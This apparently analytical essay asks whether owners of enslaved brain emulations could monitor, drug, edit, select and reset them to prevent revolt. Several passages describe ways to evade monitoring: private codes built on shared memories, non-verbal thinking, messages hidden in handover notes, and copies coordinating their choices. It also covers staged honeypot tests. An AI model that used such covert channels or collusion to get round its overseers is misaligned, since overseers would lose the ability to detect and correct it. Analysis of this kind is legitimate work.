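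Some plans might be mental images. In *Mind captioning*, a decoder that had learned from people's brain activity while they watched videos, not from words, generated written descriptions of videos they recalled on request. The paper calls the method an interpretive interface, not a literal reconstruction. It leaves tests on mind-wandering and dreams to future work, and a worker's unspoken plan would probably be more like those than like a video she recalls on request.

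Ienca distinguishes decoding what someone is thinking now from estimating her traits and risks. For example, a statistical marker of depression risk reveals something intimate about a person, but not her thoughts. An owner could look for a similar marker of rebelliousness. Such a marker might identify workers who need closer monitoring, but could not show whether any of them were planning to revolt.

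In the interview *Nita Farahany on the neurotechnology already being used to convict criminals*, the legal scholar imagines an employer who notices that some workers' brainwaves are synchronising in suspicious ways, combines this with other surveillance, and stops them from forming a union. But she says that people's brainwaves also synchronise when they work together. Synchrony would therefore suggest that workers were cooperating, but it wouldn't show what they were working on. Copies of one original might also have similar brain activity just because they were doing the same job.

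Hanson proposes using one emulation to read another. He argues that two emulations could read the surface of each other's minds if matching areas of their brains were in matching states of activity. An owner could copy activity from a worker's brain into the same areas of a listener's brain and let the listener interpret it, so the owner would not need to understand how brains encode thoughts. The method should work best when the worker and listener are copies of the same original, and less well the longer they have lived apart.

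Nobody has tried this, and it would reveal only a worker's conscious thoughts at that moment. Someone who plans to escape next year spends most of her time thinking about other things, while the plan exists only as a memory. The decoders described above also use current activity. An owner would therefore need to monitor a worker continuously or catch her while she was thinking about the plan. The listener would also have to report honestly what she had experienced.

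### How workers could evade monitoring

In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues published a decoder for functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. They trained it on scans of people listening to podcasts, then tried to use it to recover the gist of stories that those people heard or imagined. *Neural Reconstruction in Disorders of Consciousness* reports that this kind of decoding produced nothing meaningful unless healthy participants actively cooperated. The paper adds that this might not be true of other recording methods or of patients.

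An emulation would find it harder to refuse. She might be able to think about something else during an hour in a scanner, but her owner could monitor her for years, and she can't plan a plot without thinking about it. She also couldn't easily withhold training data, because she produces it whenever she speaks at work.

Subtler resistance might still work. *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading* notes that an unwilling person can ruin a scan by moving, but that unless everyone does this, researchers can usually spot it because her data are noisier than other people's. Letting one's attention wander is harder to detect. Copies of one original might all think of the same trick, leaving the owner no honest copy for comparison. However, the owner could compare them with a snapshot taken before they had any reason to hide their thoughts.

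Workers could also use private codes. Copies of one original share a lifetime of memories, so a remark about a childhood holiday could carry a message that outsiders would miss. The owner could ask another copy about the holiday, but that copy might not know what the plotters had agreed the remark would mean.

A worker could avoid thinking in words, as the participant did when she remembered the arrows as a picture. The experiment shows only that this made the sequence harder to decode from one part of her motor cortex. An emulation's owner could also look in the visual areas, though the activity there would be harder to interpret. Workers would also find it hard to organise a thousand people using pictures.

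### False alarms

Suppose 100 of the firm's million workers are plotting, and the owner has a detector that catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It misses one plotter and flags the other 99, along with 9,999 innocent workers, so only one in 102 flagged workers is a plotter.

Owners could not even tell from the number of alarms whether there was a plot. With no plotters, the detector would flag about 10,000 workers, and chance would typically move that number up or down by about 100. A hundred plotters would add only 98 to the expected number.

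These accuracy figures are generous. The closest real result is probably the 98.75% for the password. It came from a willing participant thinking of "Chitty Chitty Bang Bang", a phrase the researchers chose because it was long and unusual. Kunz and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of about 93% to nearly 100%. If the owner's detector wrongly flagged 7% of innocent workers, it would produce some 70,000 false alarms.

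An owner who deleted every flagged worker would delete about a hundred innocent workers for each plotter. Testing the flagged workers again makes much more sense. If the second test were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 98 plotters and 100 innocent workers, and the owner could investigate them all. Even without the second test, spending a full subjective day investigating each of the 10,100 original suspects would take only about 1,440 emulated investigators, or 0.14% of the firm's workforce, if the owner ran the detector once a subjective week.

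An investigator could question a suspect or run a staged test on a copy of her. The investigator could also check whether the suspect's brain recognised a detail that only a plotter would know, but would first need to learn such a detail. According to Farahany, police in the United Arab Emirates have apparently used EEG in this way to obtain murder convictions, though these convictions do not show that the method is accurate.

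A bigger problem is that two tests may well make the same mistakes. A worker whose angry daydreams set off the first test could easily set off the second. Copying makes this worse. Each original has 10,000 copies, which is 1% of the workforce, so nearly all the false alarms could come from copies of one original who likes to imagine mutinies. A similar test would flag them all again. The owner would soon notice the pattern and could make the detector less sensitive for those copies, but would then be more likely to miss a real plot among them.

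Rollback lets the owner act without finding out who is guilty. Suppose the owner runs the detector once a subjective week (every ten calendar minutes) and returns each flagged worker to her snapshot from the week before. The firm loses about 1% of its work, and the plotters who were caught forget everything they planned that week. This deals well with false alarms when plots are recent. But if a plot might be a year old, the owner would have to roll each flagged worker back a year. Doing this every week would lose the firm more than half of its work. If the detector's errors were random, it would also flag 41% of innocent workers at least once a year.

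Frequent testing gives the owner more chances to catch a plotter the detector missed. If its misses are random, the plotter has only a one in 10,000 chance of passing two tests in a row. But if it misses her because she never thinks about the plot in words, she could pass every test and, after each rollback, use a private code to recruit the others again.

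## Changing an emulated mind with simulated drugs and edits

An owner who cannot tell which workers are plotting a revolt could try to change all of them so that none wants to revolt. The simplest method, neurochemical intervention, alters mood or behavior by changing the simulated action of neurotransmitters, hormones or drugs. The owner could also stimulate chosen groups of neurons or try to rewrite a particular belief.

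### What a drug does in a brain and in a model

When a pulse reaches the end of a neuron, the neuron releases a chemical transmitter into the synapse, the narrow gap between it and the next cell. The transmitter binds to receptors on that cell and makes it more or less likely to fire. Pumps then carry the transmitter back into the first neuron, or enzymes break it down. Drugs can interfere with any of these steps. Amphetamine increases the release of dopamine, while most antipsychotics block dopamine receptors. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a common type of antidepressant, block the pumps that remove serotonin.

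Suppose an emulation represents all of this. In the simplest standard model, a transmitter occupies a fraction C / (C + K) of its receptors, where C is its concentration and K is the concentration that would fill half of them. A drug that competes for the same receptors in effect multiplies K. If C equals K, the transmitter fills half the receptors, and a drug that multiplies K by ten reduces that to one in eleven. The owner can therefore simulate this drug by changing one number, and can change it in a single brain region if the drug would cause trouble elsewhere. To imitate an SSRI, the owner would slow the simulated pumps, and the simulation would then compute how much serotonin builds up.

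A coarser emulation might have no receptors or transmitters, only a strength for each connection, like the 2024 model of the fly brain. The owner would then have to approximate the drug, perhaps by strengthening every connection from the neurons that release serotonin. This would be a poor substitute, because serotonin acts on more than a dozen types of receptor, exciting some cells and inhibiting others, and drifts to cells that share no synapse with the neuron that released it. The emulation's builders would also have tested it mainly against undrugged brains, so they would have little reason to trust its behaviour in a drugged state.

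### Chemical shifts, circuit stimulation and edits to beliefs

The more specific the change an owner wants, the more the owner has to understand about the brain.

| Intervention | What the owner changes | What the owner needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Broad chemical shift | A transmitter's action in the whole brain or a large region | How the drug acts on receptors, and how it usually affects people |
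| Circuit stimulation | The firing of a chosen group of neurons | Which neurons drive the behaviour, and where they are in this brain |
| Edit to a belief or loyalty | The connections that store it | How the brain stores it, and what else uses the same connections |

People drank alcohol and smoked opium for centuries before they knew about receptors, so an owner could start with chemical changes almost immediately. The owner would need a map of each original's brain before using stimulation.

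No one has edited a belief in this way. The closest results come from mice. In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues labelled the neurons that were active while a mouse explored a harmless box. They later reactivated those neurons with light while giving the mouse shocks in a different box. When they returned the mouse to the first box, it froze in fear, although it had never been shocked there.

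The experiment linked one place to one fear, but a worker's belief that nobody has the right to own her is connected to much more, including her memories of being free, what she knows about the history of slavery, and her opinion of the people who run the firm. If the owner removed only the belief, the worker might well arrive at it again.

### Does the ability to emulate a brain imply the ability to edit it?

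Hanson bases his view that owners could change little on a comparison of emulation with porting software, which he repeated in John Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*. *The Age of Em* accordingly assumes that nobody can usefully reorganise an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks. The limit is not especially tight, since Hanson supposes in his analysis of wages that 1,000 useful tweaks are available, and he allows that tweaks might as much as double IQ before the returns diminish.

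The psychiatrist Scott Alexander thought that limited tweaks would be enough to transform workers. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), he compared making them to changing the background colour of a web page, which someone who knows no HTML can work out how to do. He argued that simulated psychiatric drugs would be stronger and more versatile than real ones because an owner could ignore their effects on the body and confine them to one small region of the brain. He also thought research would be much faster, since an experimenter could run a randomised trial on thousands of copies of one person and reload any that died.

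A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argued that tolerance, the brain's declining response to a drug, need not be a problem in an emulation because the owner could reset the receptors. This would work for some drugs, but at many synapses the brain stores memories partly by changing the number of receptors, so a general reset would erase what the worker had learned. Resetting could also cancel the benefit of drugs that work through the brain's slow response to them. Such a response may be why SSRIs take weeks to relieve depression.

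Another commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that modified minds would come before faithful ones. The brain has around a hundred anatomically distinct regions, and researchers with good models of only some of them would build altered minds whether they wanted to or not. But leaving out a region is much easier than removing a grievance from a complete mind without damaging the rest.

In 1994 Hanson conceded part of the critics' case. He wrote that crude techniques, such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, could change values faster if experimenters could rerun them from identical starting points. He did not recommend this, and he suspected it was unnecessary because ordinary people's values already varied enough, but he expected that someone would do it if it worked. He also expected the era of uploads to end once people learned enough to modify brains substantially. The disagreement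 is therefore largely about how long that would take. According to Slate Star Codex, Hanson expects the era to last one or two calendar years, which is millennia for the emulations and a long time for research to make no progress.

Shulman took a position between the two. He expected most alterations that mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes to leave an emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. Experimenters would delete the failures and keep experimenting. Some successful alterations would work only on the original they were developed on, while others would also work on unrelated emulations.

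An owner might find the few good alterations without any theory of the brain. A commenter on Overcoming Bias imagined running a search algorithm over the neurochemical settings of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, scoring each copy on how well it developed game theory, and then checking whether the best settings also worked for art. The commenter called this "the stuff of nightmares". But the algorithm needs a score, and while an owner can score mathematics and count refusals, he cannot directly score loyalty. A worker who hides disloyal intentions would do as well on a test of obedience as a loyal one, so the search might find settings that make workers better at lying.

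Rare behaviour is also hard to study, even with a huge supply of copies. Suppose 1% of workers refuse an order each week, and the owner wants to know whether a simulated drug halves that rate. By the usual standards (5% significance and 80% power), a trial would need about 4,700 treated copies and as many untreated ones, which the example firm could easily supply. Now suppose that one worker in 10,000 is plotting. To test whether the drug halves that rate, the owner would need about 470,000 copies in each group, together nearly the entire workforce, and would have to identify the plotters correctly in both. Running the copies faster would help with slow effects, since a trial lasting one subjective year would take less than nine hours at 1,000 times human speed.

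The critics therefore seem right that owners could soon learn to change common, visible behaviour, but their argument is much weaker for hidden and unusual intentions, which matter more for revolt.

### Oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a transmitter, once looked like a drug for producing trust. Kosfeld and colleagues (2005), in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, gave men a nasal spray of oxytocin or a placebo, then had them play a game with strangers. An investor chose how much money to send to a trustee, the experimenters tripled it, and the trustee decided how much to return. Of the 29 investors on oxytocin, 13 (45%) sent the maximum, compared with 6 of 29 (21%) on placebo. Oxytocin made no clear difference when a random device determined the return, so it did not seem to make the men more willing to risk money in general.

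Later results were much weaker. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) used a different test, in which participants put confidential information in an envelope and showed their trust by how open they left it. An earlier study had found a very large effect. Lane's team tried twice to reproduce it and failed, which ruled out a large effect but not a small one. The review *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* reports that six studies had failed to replicate the original trust experiment by 2015.

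Ernst Fehr, the economist who led the 2005 team, then joined a much larger replication, reported in *Oxytocin and Trust*. The researchers recruited 677 men in Germany and Belgium. Some sat at a table together before playing, as in the original experiment, while others never met. The researchers expected oxytocin to work better after a meeting, but found no effect on trust among the men who had met. They concluded in 2020 that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed". An exploratory analysis did suggest an effect among men who were low in trust to begin with and had not met the other players.

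*Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust* (Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility in a preregistered, fully anonymous experiment on 359 such men. Oxytocin increased trusting behaviour by roughly 15%. The University of Zurich, where Fehr works, presents this as robust evidence of a selective effect.

This is probably the best evidence that changing one chemical can make a distrustful person more trusting, and enslaved workers would have good reason to be distrustful. The effect could be larger in an emulation, because an owner could act on every receptor directly, whereas scientists are unsure how much oxytocin reaches the brain from a nasal spray. But trusting a stranger 15% more in one decision about money is much less than obeying an owner.

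Increasing an enslaved emulation's trust could even work against her owner. *Oxytocin Facilitates Social Learning by Promoting Conformity to Trusted Individuals* (2019) argues that the hormone makes people conform more to those they already trust, who in her case are likely to be her fellow copies. The paper also describes a study in which women who had been treated unfairly in a trust game became less forgiving after taking oxytocin, which it treats as evidence that the hormone does not produce "blind trust". If so, the worker would keep some of her own judgement, and an owner could not rely on oxytocin to make her trust him blindly. We can't tell from these games whether long-term treatment would affect initiative or attention at work.

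The Overcoming Bias commenter who proposed resetting tolerance also suggested making workers fall in love with the boss or the company, since scientists can change whether voles form lasting pair bonds by manipulating chemicals such as oxytocin. The vole results have since become less clear. Drugs that block the oxytocin receptor had prevented prairie voles from bonding, but in 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues reported that voles bred without the receptor bonded normally. Apparently the brain can develop other ways to form these bonds.

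### Serotonin drugs and stimulants

Drugs that raise serotonin affect behavior closer to refusal. Brian Knutson and colleagues (1998) gave 51 healthy volunteers either paroxetine, an SSRI, or a placebo for four weeks. Those on paroxetine became less hostile and cooperated more when solving a puzzle with a partner. Molly Crockett and colleagues (2010) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. After a single dose of citalopram, another SSRI, people rejected fewer unfair offers. An emulation who stops work in protest also accepts a loss in order to impose one on someone who has treated her unfairly, so an owner might hope the same drug would keep her working.

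Experiments on monkeys suggest that a treatment that makes one resentful worker calmer could turn another into a confident leader. In 1991 Michael Raleigh and colleagues removed the dominant male from each of 12 groups of vervet monkeys and treated one of the two remaining males. Whenever they gave him a drug that increased serotonin activity, he became the new dominant male. When they gave him a drug that reduced it, his untreated rival did.

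SSRIs can also affect work. Christelle Langley and colleagues (2023) gave 66 healthy volunteers the SSRI escitalopram or a placebo for at least three weeks. The drug had little effect on standard tests of attention and memory, but volunteers who took it made less use of feedback when learning which choices were rewarded. A worker with the same problem might pass a routine check and still be slow to notice that her methods no longer worked.

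Alexander was more worried about stimulants. He imagined an emulation that starts thinking about philosophy while drafting a contract, and an employer who responds by raising its dose of simulated Adderall. He wrote that workers might become neurologically unable to let their minds wander, and that nobody would need to worry about addiction or heart trouble.

But a drug that makes a worker concentrate harder doesn't necessarily improve the work. In an experiment by Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023), 40 healthy people tried to fit the most valuable set of items into a knapsack with a weight limit. On methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine or modafinil, they spent more time and made more moves than on placebo, but chose sets that were worth less. People who performed above average on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. An owner who copied only the best workers would therefore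 have the most to lose from giving them simulated versions of these drugs.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that a wandering mind searches for hidden problems and opportunities, and that breaks improve output for reasons mostly unrelated to motivation. He offered no assurances about the long term, but he could not see "thoughtless workers being the most productive" in the early period his book describes. In *Chace on Age of Em*, he discussed imperfect emulations, noting that people on recreational drugs are very good emulations of normal people but are worth much less in most jobs. A small departure from normal brain function can therefore make an emulation much less valuable to its owner.

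### Turning aggression on and off in mice

Stimulation gives much more precise control than any drug. In 2011 Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues used light to activate neurons in a small part of the hypothalamus of male mice. The mice attacked females, which they normally would not, and even an inflated glove. Silencing neurons in the same area reversibly reduced attacks on intruders. In 2014 Hyosang Lee and colleagues targeted only the cells in that area that carry an oestrogen receptor. Silencing these cells stopped a fight already in progress. Weak stimulation tended to produce mounting and strong stimulation produced attack, so even this small group of cells had more than one function.

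An owner with a good map could probably use similar cells to stop an emulation from attacking someone in a rage, without slowing down the rest of her brain. The mouse experiments did not test whether silencing these cells impairs judgement or attention, and they could not show how it would affect a person's work. The larger problem for the owner is that very little revolt involves angry attacks. A worker can falsify the accounts or copy a snapshot to an outside computer while calm.

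Reward circuits would be more useful to an owner. Alexander noted that Hanson's book never mentions "wireheading", the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres, and he thought a worker whose boss controls those centres is worse off than a slave. In 2002 Sanjiv Talwar and colleagues used such stimulation to steer rats over ladders and rubble and into brightly lit open spaces, which rats usually avoid. They signalled left or right by stimulating the brain area for the whiskers, and rewarded each correct turn by stimulating a reward pathway.

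The rats obeyed because the experimenters could see each turn and reward it at once. An owner could do the same with a worker who checks forms. With complex work, however, the owner would have to reward whatever looked good at the time, and the worker would learn to produce that, whether or not it was useful. An owner who rewarded a worker constantly would remove the worker's reason to work. And if the reward were as powerful as Alexander feared, the whole workforce would have a strong new motive to seize the controls.

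### What lobotomy did to its patients

In a lobotomy, surgeons cut connections between the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain. António Egas Moniz introduced the operation in Lisbon in 1935 and reported that most of his first 20 patients had recovered or improved. Geoffrey Tooth and Mary Newton (1961) surveyed about 10,000 operations performed in England and Wales between 1942 and 1954 for the British government. They classed 41% of patients as recovered or greatly improved and 25% as unchanged, while 4% had died. The survey had no control group, so nobody knows how many patients would have improved without the operation.

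Hospitals liked lobotomy partly because it made some patients easier to manage, but many of those patients lost their initiative along with their agitation. Walter Freeman, who promoted the operation in the United States, called the result a "surgically induced childhood". Other patients became tactless or impulsive, so surgeons could not count on the operation to make patients obedient. Scores on standard intelligence tests often changed little, even in patients who could no longer plan ahead or keep a job.

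Unlike Freeman, an owner could try a cut on a copy, restore the copy if it went badly, and test thousands of smaller cuts in search of one that removed defiance and spared everything else. But such a cut may not exist, because managing a large project and organising an escape take the same abilities. In both, a worker has to form her own plans, keep to them for months and notice when an instruction makes no sense. Hanson expects most emulations to have complex jobs that depend on discretion and creativity. A lobotomised worker would be close to useless in those jobs, though she might be good enough for piecework.

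### What these changes could prevent, and how they could fail

Chemical changes look most useful against a collective revolt, which needs many people with the energy to organise and the confidence to take risks. The owner could dull only the workers who do routine jobs, but the untreated engineers and managers would be the people best placed to lead a revolt. Even a good treatment would only reduce the risk. If a drug halved the 0.5% risk per generation in the earlier calculation, the yearly risk would fall from 18% to about 9.5%.

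Calming drugs might also prevent refusals that come from anger or pride. They would be less effective on a worker who has decided, after thinking about it, that she should not obey. A dose strong enough to stop her from objecting might also stop her from working properly.

Sabotage would be harder to prevent, because a calm worker still knows where the weak points are. If the treatment made everyone slightly careless, deliberate mistakes would also be easier to hide among accidental ones. A worker could exaggerate the side effects and claim she could no longer do a task. The treatment might make workers less inclined to try to escape, but whoever ran an escaped copy could reverse it, because the simulated drug is only a setting.

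A reliable edit to beliefs or loyalties could in principle prevent all four forms of revolt, but owners would take longer to learn how to make this change than any other, and it would be the hardest to test. Shulman warned that competition could force owners to adopt alterations that raise productivity at the risk of insanity or a change of values, so a firm might accidentally create rebels while trying to make its emulations more productive.

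An owner could test whether a treatment damages a worker by starting two copies from the same snapshot, treating one and giving both the same job. Measuring speed and accuracy on familiar tasks would not be enough, given what happened with lobotomy, so the owner should also check whether the treated copy reports problems unprompted, drops methods that stop working and finishes long projects without reminders. Flat speech, repeated mistakes and a loss of interest in colleagues would be warning signs. Some kinds of damage might appear only after years, so the comparison would have to continue for as long as the owner used the treatment.

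The owner could detect a treatment wearing off by adding a third, newly treated copy and comparing her with a worker who had been treated for years. If the long-treated worker had begun to think and act more like the untreated copy, her brain had probably adapted. Checking the drug's setting would not reveal this, because other circuits could take over while the setting stayed the same, as seems to have happened in the voles. The owner would have to compare brain activity as well as behaviour, because a worker who noticed her old anger returning could keep acting calm.

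## Choosing docile originals, testing copies and resetting them

An owner could copy people who have very little wish to resist, rather than removing that wish from ordinary minds. The owner could then test the copies before giving them real work, and replace each worker with a fresh copy before her character had time to change. An owner could begin doing this with little knowledge of how the brain works.

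### Caplan's case for selection

An owner can fill a million jobs with copies of 100 people, and so can be far choosier than an ordinary employer, who has to hire all sorts of people. On Econlib (2016), Caplan asked why most emulations wouldn't be copies of "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". In his July post, he added that humans would at first control which brains to copy and the circumstances in which the copies woke up. He compared emulations to farm animals, which people have bred for docility, and so saw little reason to fear organised rebellion.

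Caplan argues in *Robin's Turing Test* (Bet On It) that docile slaves would also be more profitable, because their owners would not need to spend resources frightening them. In *Hanson's Predictions* (Bet On It), he describes workers who identify with their owners' interests, never make excuses and have no reason to form groups of their own.

As a rough calculation, suppose an owner can choose from eight billion people and wants 100 who are in the top thousandth for ability and otherwise as docile as possible. If ability and docility are unrelated, the owner can take the most docile one in 80,000 of the eight million able candidates. If docility is normally distributed, these 100 people are at least 4.2 standard deviations more docile than average. But the owner sees only test scores. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how docile people would actually be as slaves, someone who scores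 4.2 standard deviations above average will typically be only 2.1 above average in docility, a level that about 2% of people reach. The correlation may be lower than 0.5, since no one has checked whether personality tests predict the behaviour of enslaved emulations.

The comparison with farm animals also overstates what selection can do. Farmers chose docile parents in each generation, so their animals could become tamer than any wild ancestor. An owner can scan only people who exist. Shulman describes a process closer to breeding, in which experimenters would train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best performers as the template for the next "generation", and delete the rest. He proposed this to raise productivity. If an owner used it to raise obedience, it might produce better liars, as a search through drug settings might.

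### Hanson's reply from personality research

In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reported that researchers treat docility as part of passivity, along with being submissive, dependent and pliant. Of the five traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality, passive people tend above all to be high in neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions. They also tend to be agreeable and less open to new ideas and experiences. Of these three traits, Hanson thought only agreeableness suggested higher productivity in most jobs, because neurotic people are less productive and the effect of openness depends on the job.

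An owner who selected only for docility would therefore tend to get anxious workers with little curiosity. Such workers might be slow to join a revolt, but they might also break down, and the owner would lose their work anyway. However, these correlations describe averages, and Caplan's owner needs only 100 exceptions. There are probably people who are docile, calm and inventive. Hanson's evidence suggests that they are rarer and harder to find, but it does not show that an owner would have to do without them.

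There is little evidence from slavery. Hanson found no data on docility, but he did find that slaves in the American South sold for more if sellers guaranteed that the slaves would not run away, which is close to paying for docility. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, warned that some statements in Hanson's literature review are wrong, so its lack of data on docility is weak evidence that buyers didn't care about it.

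Hanson was more convincing about modern jobs. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he wrote that the most productive people he knew were not remotely robot-like, and challenged Caplan to name workers who were. He had used dozens of articles on productivity for his book and found none claiming that such workers did best in modern jobs. Replying to Scott Alexander on Overcoming Bias, he noted that workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to those who build relationships and handle office politics. Those skills would also help someone organise a revolt, but an owner who rejected everyone who had them would have weaker managers.

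The two economists partly agree. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson accepts that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than workers today, and rejects only extreme submission. He notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that workers in rich countries now accept being ranked more openly than most foragers or farmers would have. But moderate submissiveness would not show that revolt is impossible, since many people who usually obey will refuse some orders.

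The owner may not be free to choose the originals either. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson points out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either the people scanned expect decent treatment or someone kills them against their will. He expects the first originals to be well-paid volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. If an owner later enslaved copies of such a volunteer, every copy would remember agreeing to something else. Matt Cederholm, a commenter on Caplan's July post, suggested copying people who enjoy servitude. Such people might knowingly volunteer, but someone who enjoys serving an employer she chose may not enjoy serving whoever buys her.

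### How Shulman would produce loyal copies

Shulman's 2010 paper describes how to make large numbers of emulations with motives that others can trust. The steps are:

1. Save a snapshot of an emulation who seems to have the right motives. Every copy made from it starts with the same ones.
2. Give copies exhaustive psychological tests.
3. Put copies through staged tests, which are false situations designed to show how they would act if they believed them real.
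4. Inspect the emulation software directly for signs of loyalty or disloyalty.
5. Start fresh copies from the snapshot and run each for a short time.
6. Delete each copy before experience changes her values, and replace her with another from the same snapshot.

Shulman thought a government could use this to staff a uniform army, bureaucracy and police force, perhaps with one such copy watching each of the other residents. For his treaty inspectors, he suggested keeping messages public and too short to contain codes.

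Staged tests are much easier to run on emulations than on people. The blog Cold Takes notes that whoever controls a digital person's virtual environment can decide what she experiences. An owner could show one copy an unguarded network connection, and another copy the same connection along with a letter from a friend outside. If only the second copy tried to escape, the owner would know the letter made the difference.

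Routine resetting, unlike a rollback after an alarm, does not depend on anyone noticing trouble. If the owner of the example firm resets each worker once a subjective month, each worker is reset every 43 calendar minutes. Any plot that takes longer than a subjective month to organise has to be recorded outside the workers' memories. But a fresh copy needs handover notes to continue her predecessor's work, and those notes can carry a message from one copy to the next.

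Hanson objected in *Shulman On Superorgs* that relying on brief copies would lose what each had learned about her task and could greatly reduce innovation. He also doubted that values can be kept the same while everything else adapts. In a large mind, values may not be separate from the parts that learn a job, so a copy who becomes a good negotiator may also come to value different things. Finding and removing such differences could be expensive. Hanson noted that winning systems, in nature and in human organisations, often enforce shared values on a small scale but do so much less on a larger one. Evolution and culture have also long shaped people to be loyal team members. If greater loyalty had no drawbacks, they might already have produced it, so he expected further gains to reduce something else, such as mental agility.

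The cost of keeping values aligned depends heavily on how many copies share a snapshot. Suppose the owner lets workers learn for a subjective year, saves a new snapshot, and runs 1,000 one-day staged tests on it, which take about 2.7 subjective years in total. If 10,000 copies then work from that snapshot for a year, testing adds less than 0.03% to the computing bill. But if only one specialist works from it, the owner runs 2.7 years of tests for each year of her work. Extensive testing is therefore cheap for workers copied in large numbers, such as form-checkers, but very expensive for the one engineer who maintains the control software and could do far more damage.

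### Copies who have not agreed to deletion

Shulman was describing superorganisms, whose members accept deletion to serve shared aims. A willing member would want the tests to work, because a disloyal copy would threaten those aims. She might even report her own doubts, whereas an enslaved copy has strong reason to hide them.

Resetting would not help if the workers' resentment were already in the snapshot. A commenter on Hanson's post similarly argued that the members of a superorganism need a particular set of values, not just the same ones. An owner might end up with 10,000 workers who all agree that the owner has no right to hold them.

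Such a group could be very dangerous. Shulman imagines a war in which the side that strikes first wins but loses 90% of its people in retaliation. This would be a disaster for self-concerned individuals, but a superorganism could replace its dead with new copies and would regard their deaths as little different from everyday deletion. Enslaved copies with the same attitude might revolt even if they expected only 1,000 of their 10,000 to survive.

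Owners might create this attitude by accident. If they select workers who accept deletion because other copies will live on, they are also selecting workers who care about those copies. Shulman argues that even someone who cared only about her own future selves would want those selves to care about one another, and would use training to strengthen that loyalty. An owner could use the same training to build loyalty to the firm, but would then have to check that it had worked.

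Like overseers, most testers would probably be emulations, and the owner would need to trust some of them before any tested emulations existed. A later paper, *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (Shulman 2012), addresses this kind of problem. It says it would be reassuring if the first widely deployed emulations were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the existing order or to humanity. An owner could work towards such emulations slowly, using human testers and emulations that run at human speed, but would lose the advantage of fast workers in the meantime.

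### What 1,000 successful tests can show

Suppose the owner stages 1,000 false chances to resist, and no copy defects by taking one. If the tests are independent and copies defect at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no defections is (1 − p)<sup>1000</sup>. This is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the 95% upper bound on the defection rate is about 0.3%. In a workforce of a million, as many as 3,000 workers could be ready to defect.

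| Tests with no defections | 95% upper bound on the defection rate | Possible defectors in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8% | 80,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Caplan expected owners to know their workers well, partly because most would descend from a small number of exceptional people (reply to Hanson, Econlib, 2016). He proposed creating a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death reasons to excel, and holding all the other copies to what they achieved. A few dozen might be enough to measure ability if the copies did their best, but a copy who cared about the others might deliberately do badly to save them from a high quota. As the table shows, a few dozen tests would also reveal very little about rare disloyalty.

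If each test lasts one subjective day, the firm's computers could run three million in just over four calendar minutes. The owner would find it harder to make the tests different enough. Unless the model includes random noise, two copies that start from the same snapshot and receive exactly the same inputs will do exactly the same thing, so the owner would learn no more from a thousand such tests than from one.

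The tests also have to resemble the situations that workers will face. Suppose an original's copies pass every test that offers them money or freedom, then learn that the firm has also enslaved a scan of her brother. If nobody tested for this, the 0.3% bound doesn't apply, and all 10,000 copies may react the same way.

Correlation between copies changes the likely size of a revolt even when the average risk stays the same. If each of a million workers independently has a 0.3% chance of being ready to defect, the owner should expect about 3,000 defectors scattered throughout the firm. Suppose instead that each of the 100 originals has a 0.3% chance of an overlooked grievance that would make all 10,000 of her copies ready to defect. The expected number is still 3,000, but there is a 74% chance of no defectors and a 26% chance of at least 10,000.

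The owner could reduce the damage from any one grievance by using 1,000 originals with 1,000 copies each. But if the risk per original stayed the same, the chance that at least one group defects would rise to 95%, and the owner would have ten times as many personalities to study.

### Copies who decide alike

People who organise a revolt usually have to recruit others without approaching anyone who will inform on them. Suppose 10,000 ordinary conspirators each have a one in 1,000 chance of informing, and decide independently. The chance that at least one informs is over 99.99%. If 10,000 copies always made the same decision, the chance would be one in 1,000, the same as for a single conspirator. For real copies, the chance would be somewhere in between, because their experiences differ and the owner might offer some of them a larger reward for informing.

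Copies may also find it easier to resist letting others take the risks. Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* suggests copying an emulation 19 times and having the copies play a donation game. Suppose each of the 20 can give up 10 points to give one point to each of the others. Whatever the others do, a player who doesn't donate is 10 points better off. But if all of them donate, each receives 19 points and gains nine overall. A player who believes that her copies will reason exactly as she does has to choose between everyone donating and nobody donating, so she donates.

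An emulation could think about revolt in the same way. Her own participation would rarely decide the outcome and might get her deleted, so if she treats the others' choices as fixed, she will probably not join. If she thinks that her joining means nearly all her copies will join too, the revolt looks much more promising. Oesterheld expects copies to learn this kind of reasoning quickly, especially those who shared all their experiences until recently, but he warns that it may matter little in practice. Small differences in what copies know can lead them to different choices, and Hanson (1994) expected that some families of copies would be very loyal while others might fight constantly.

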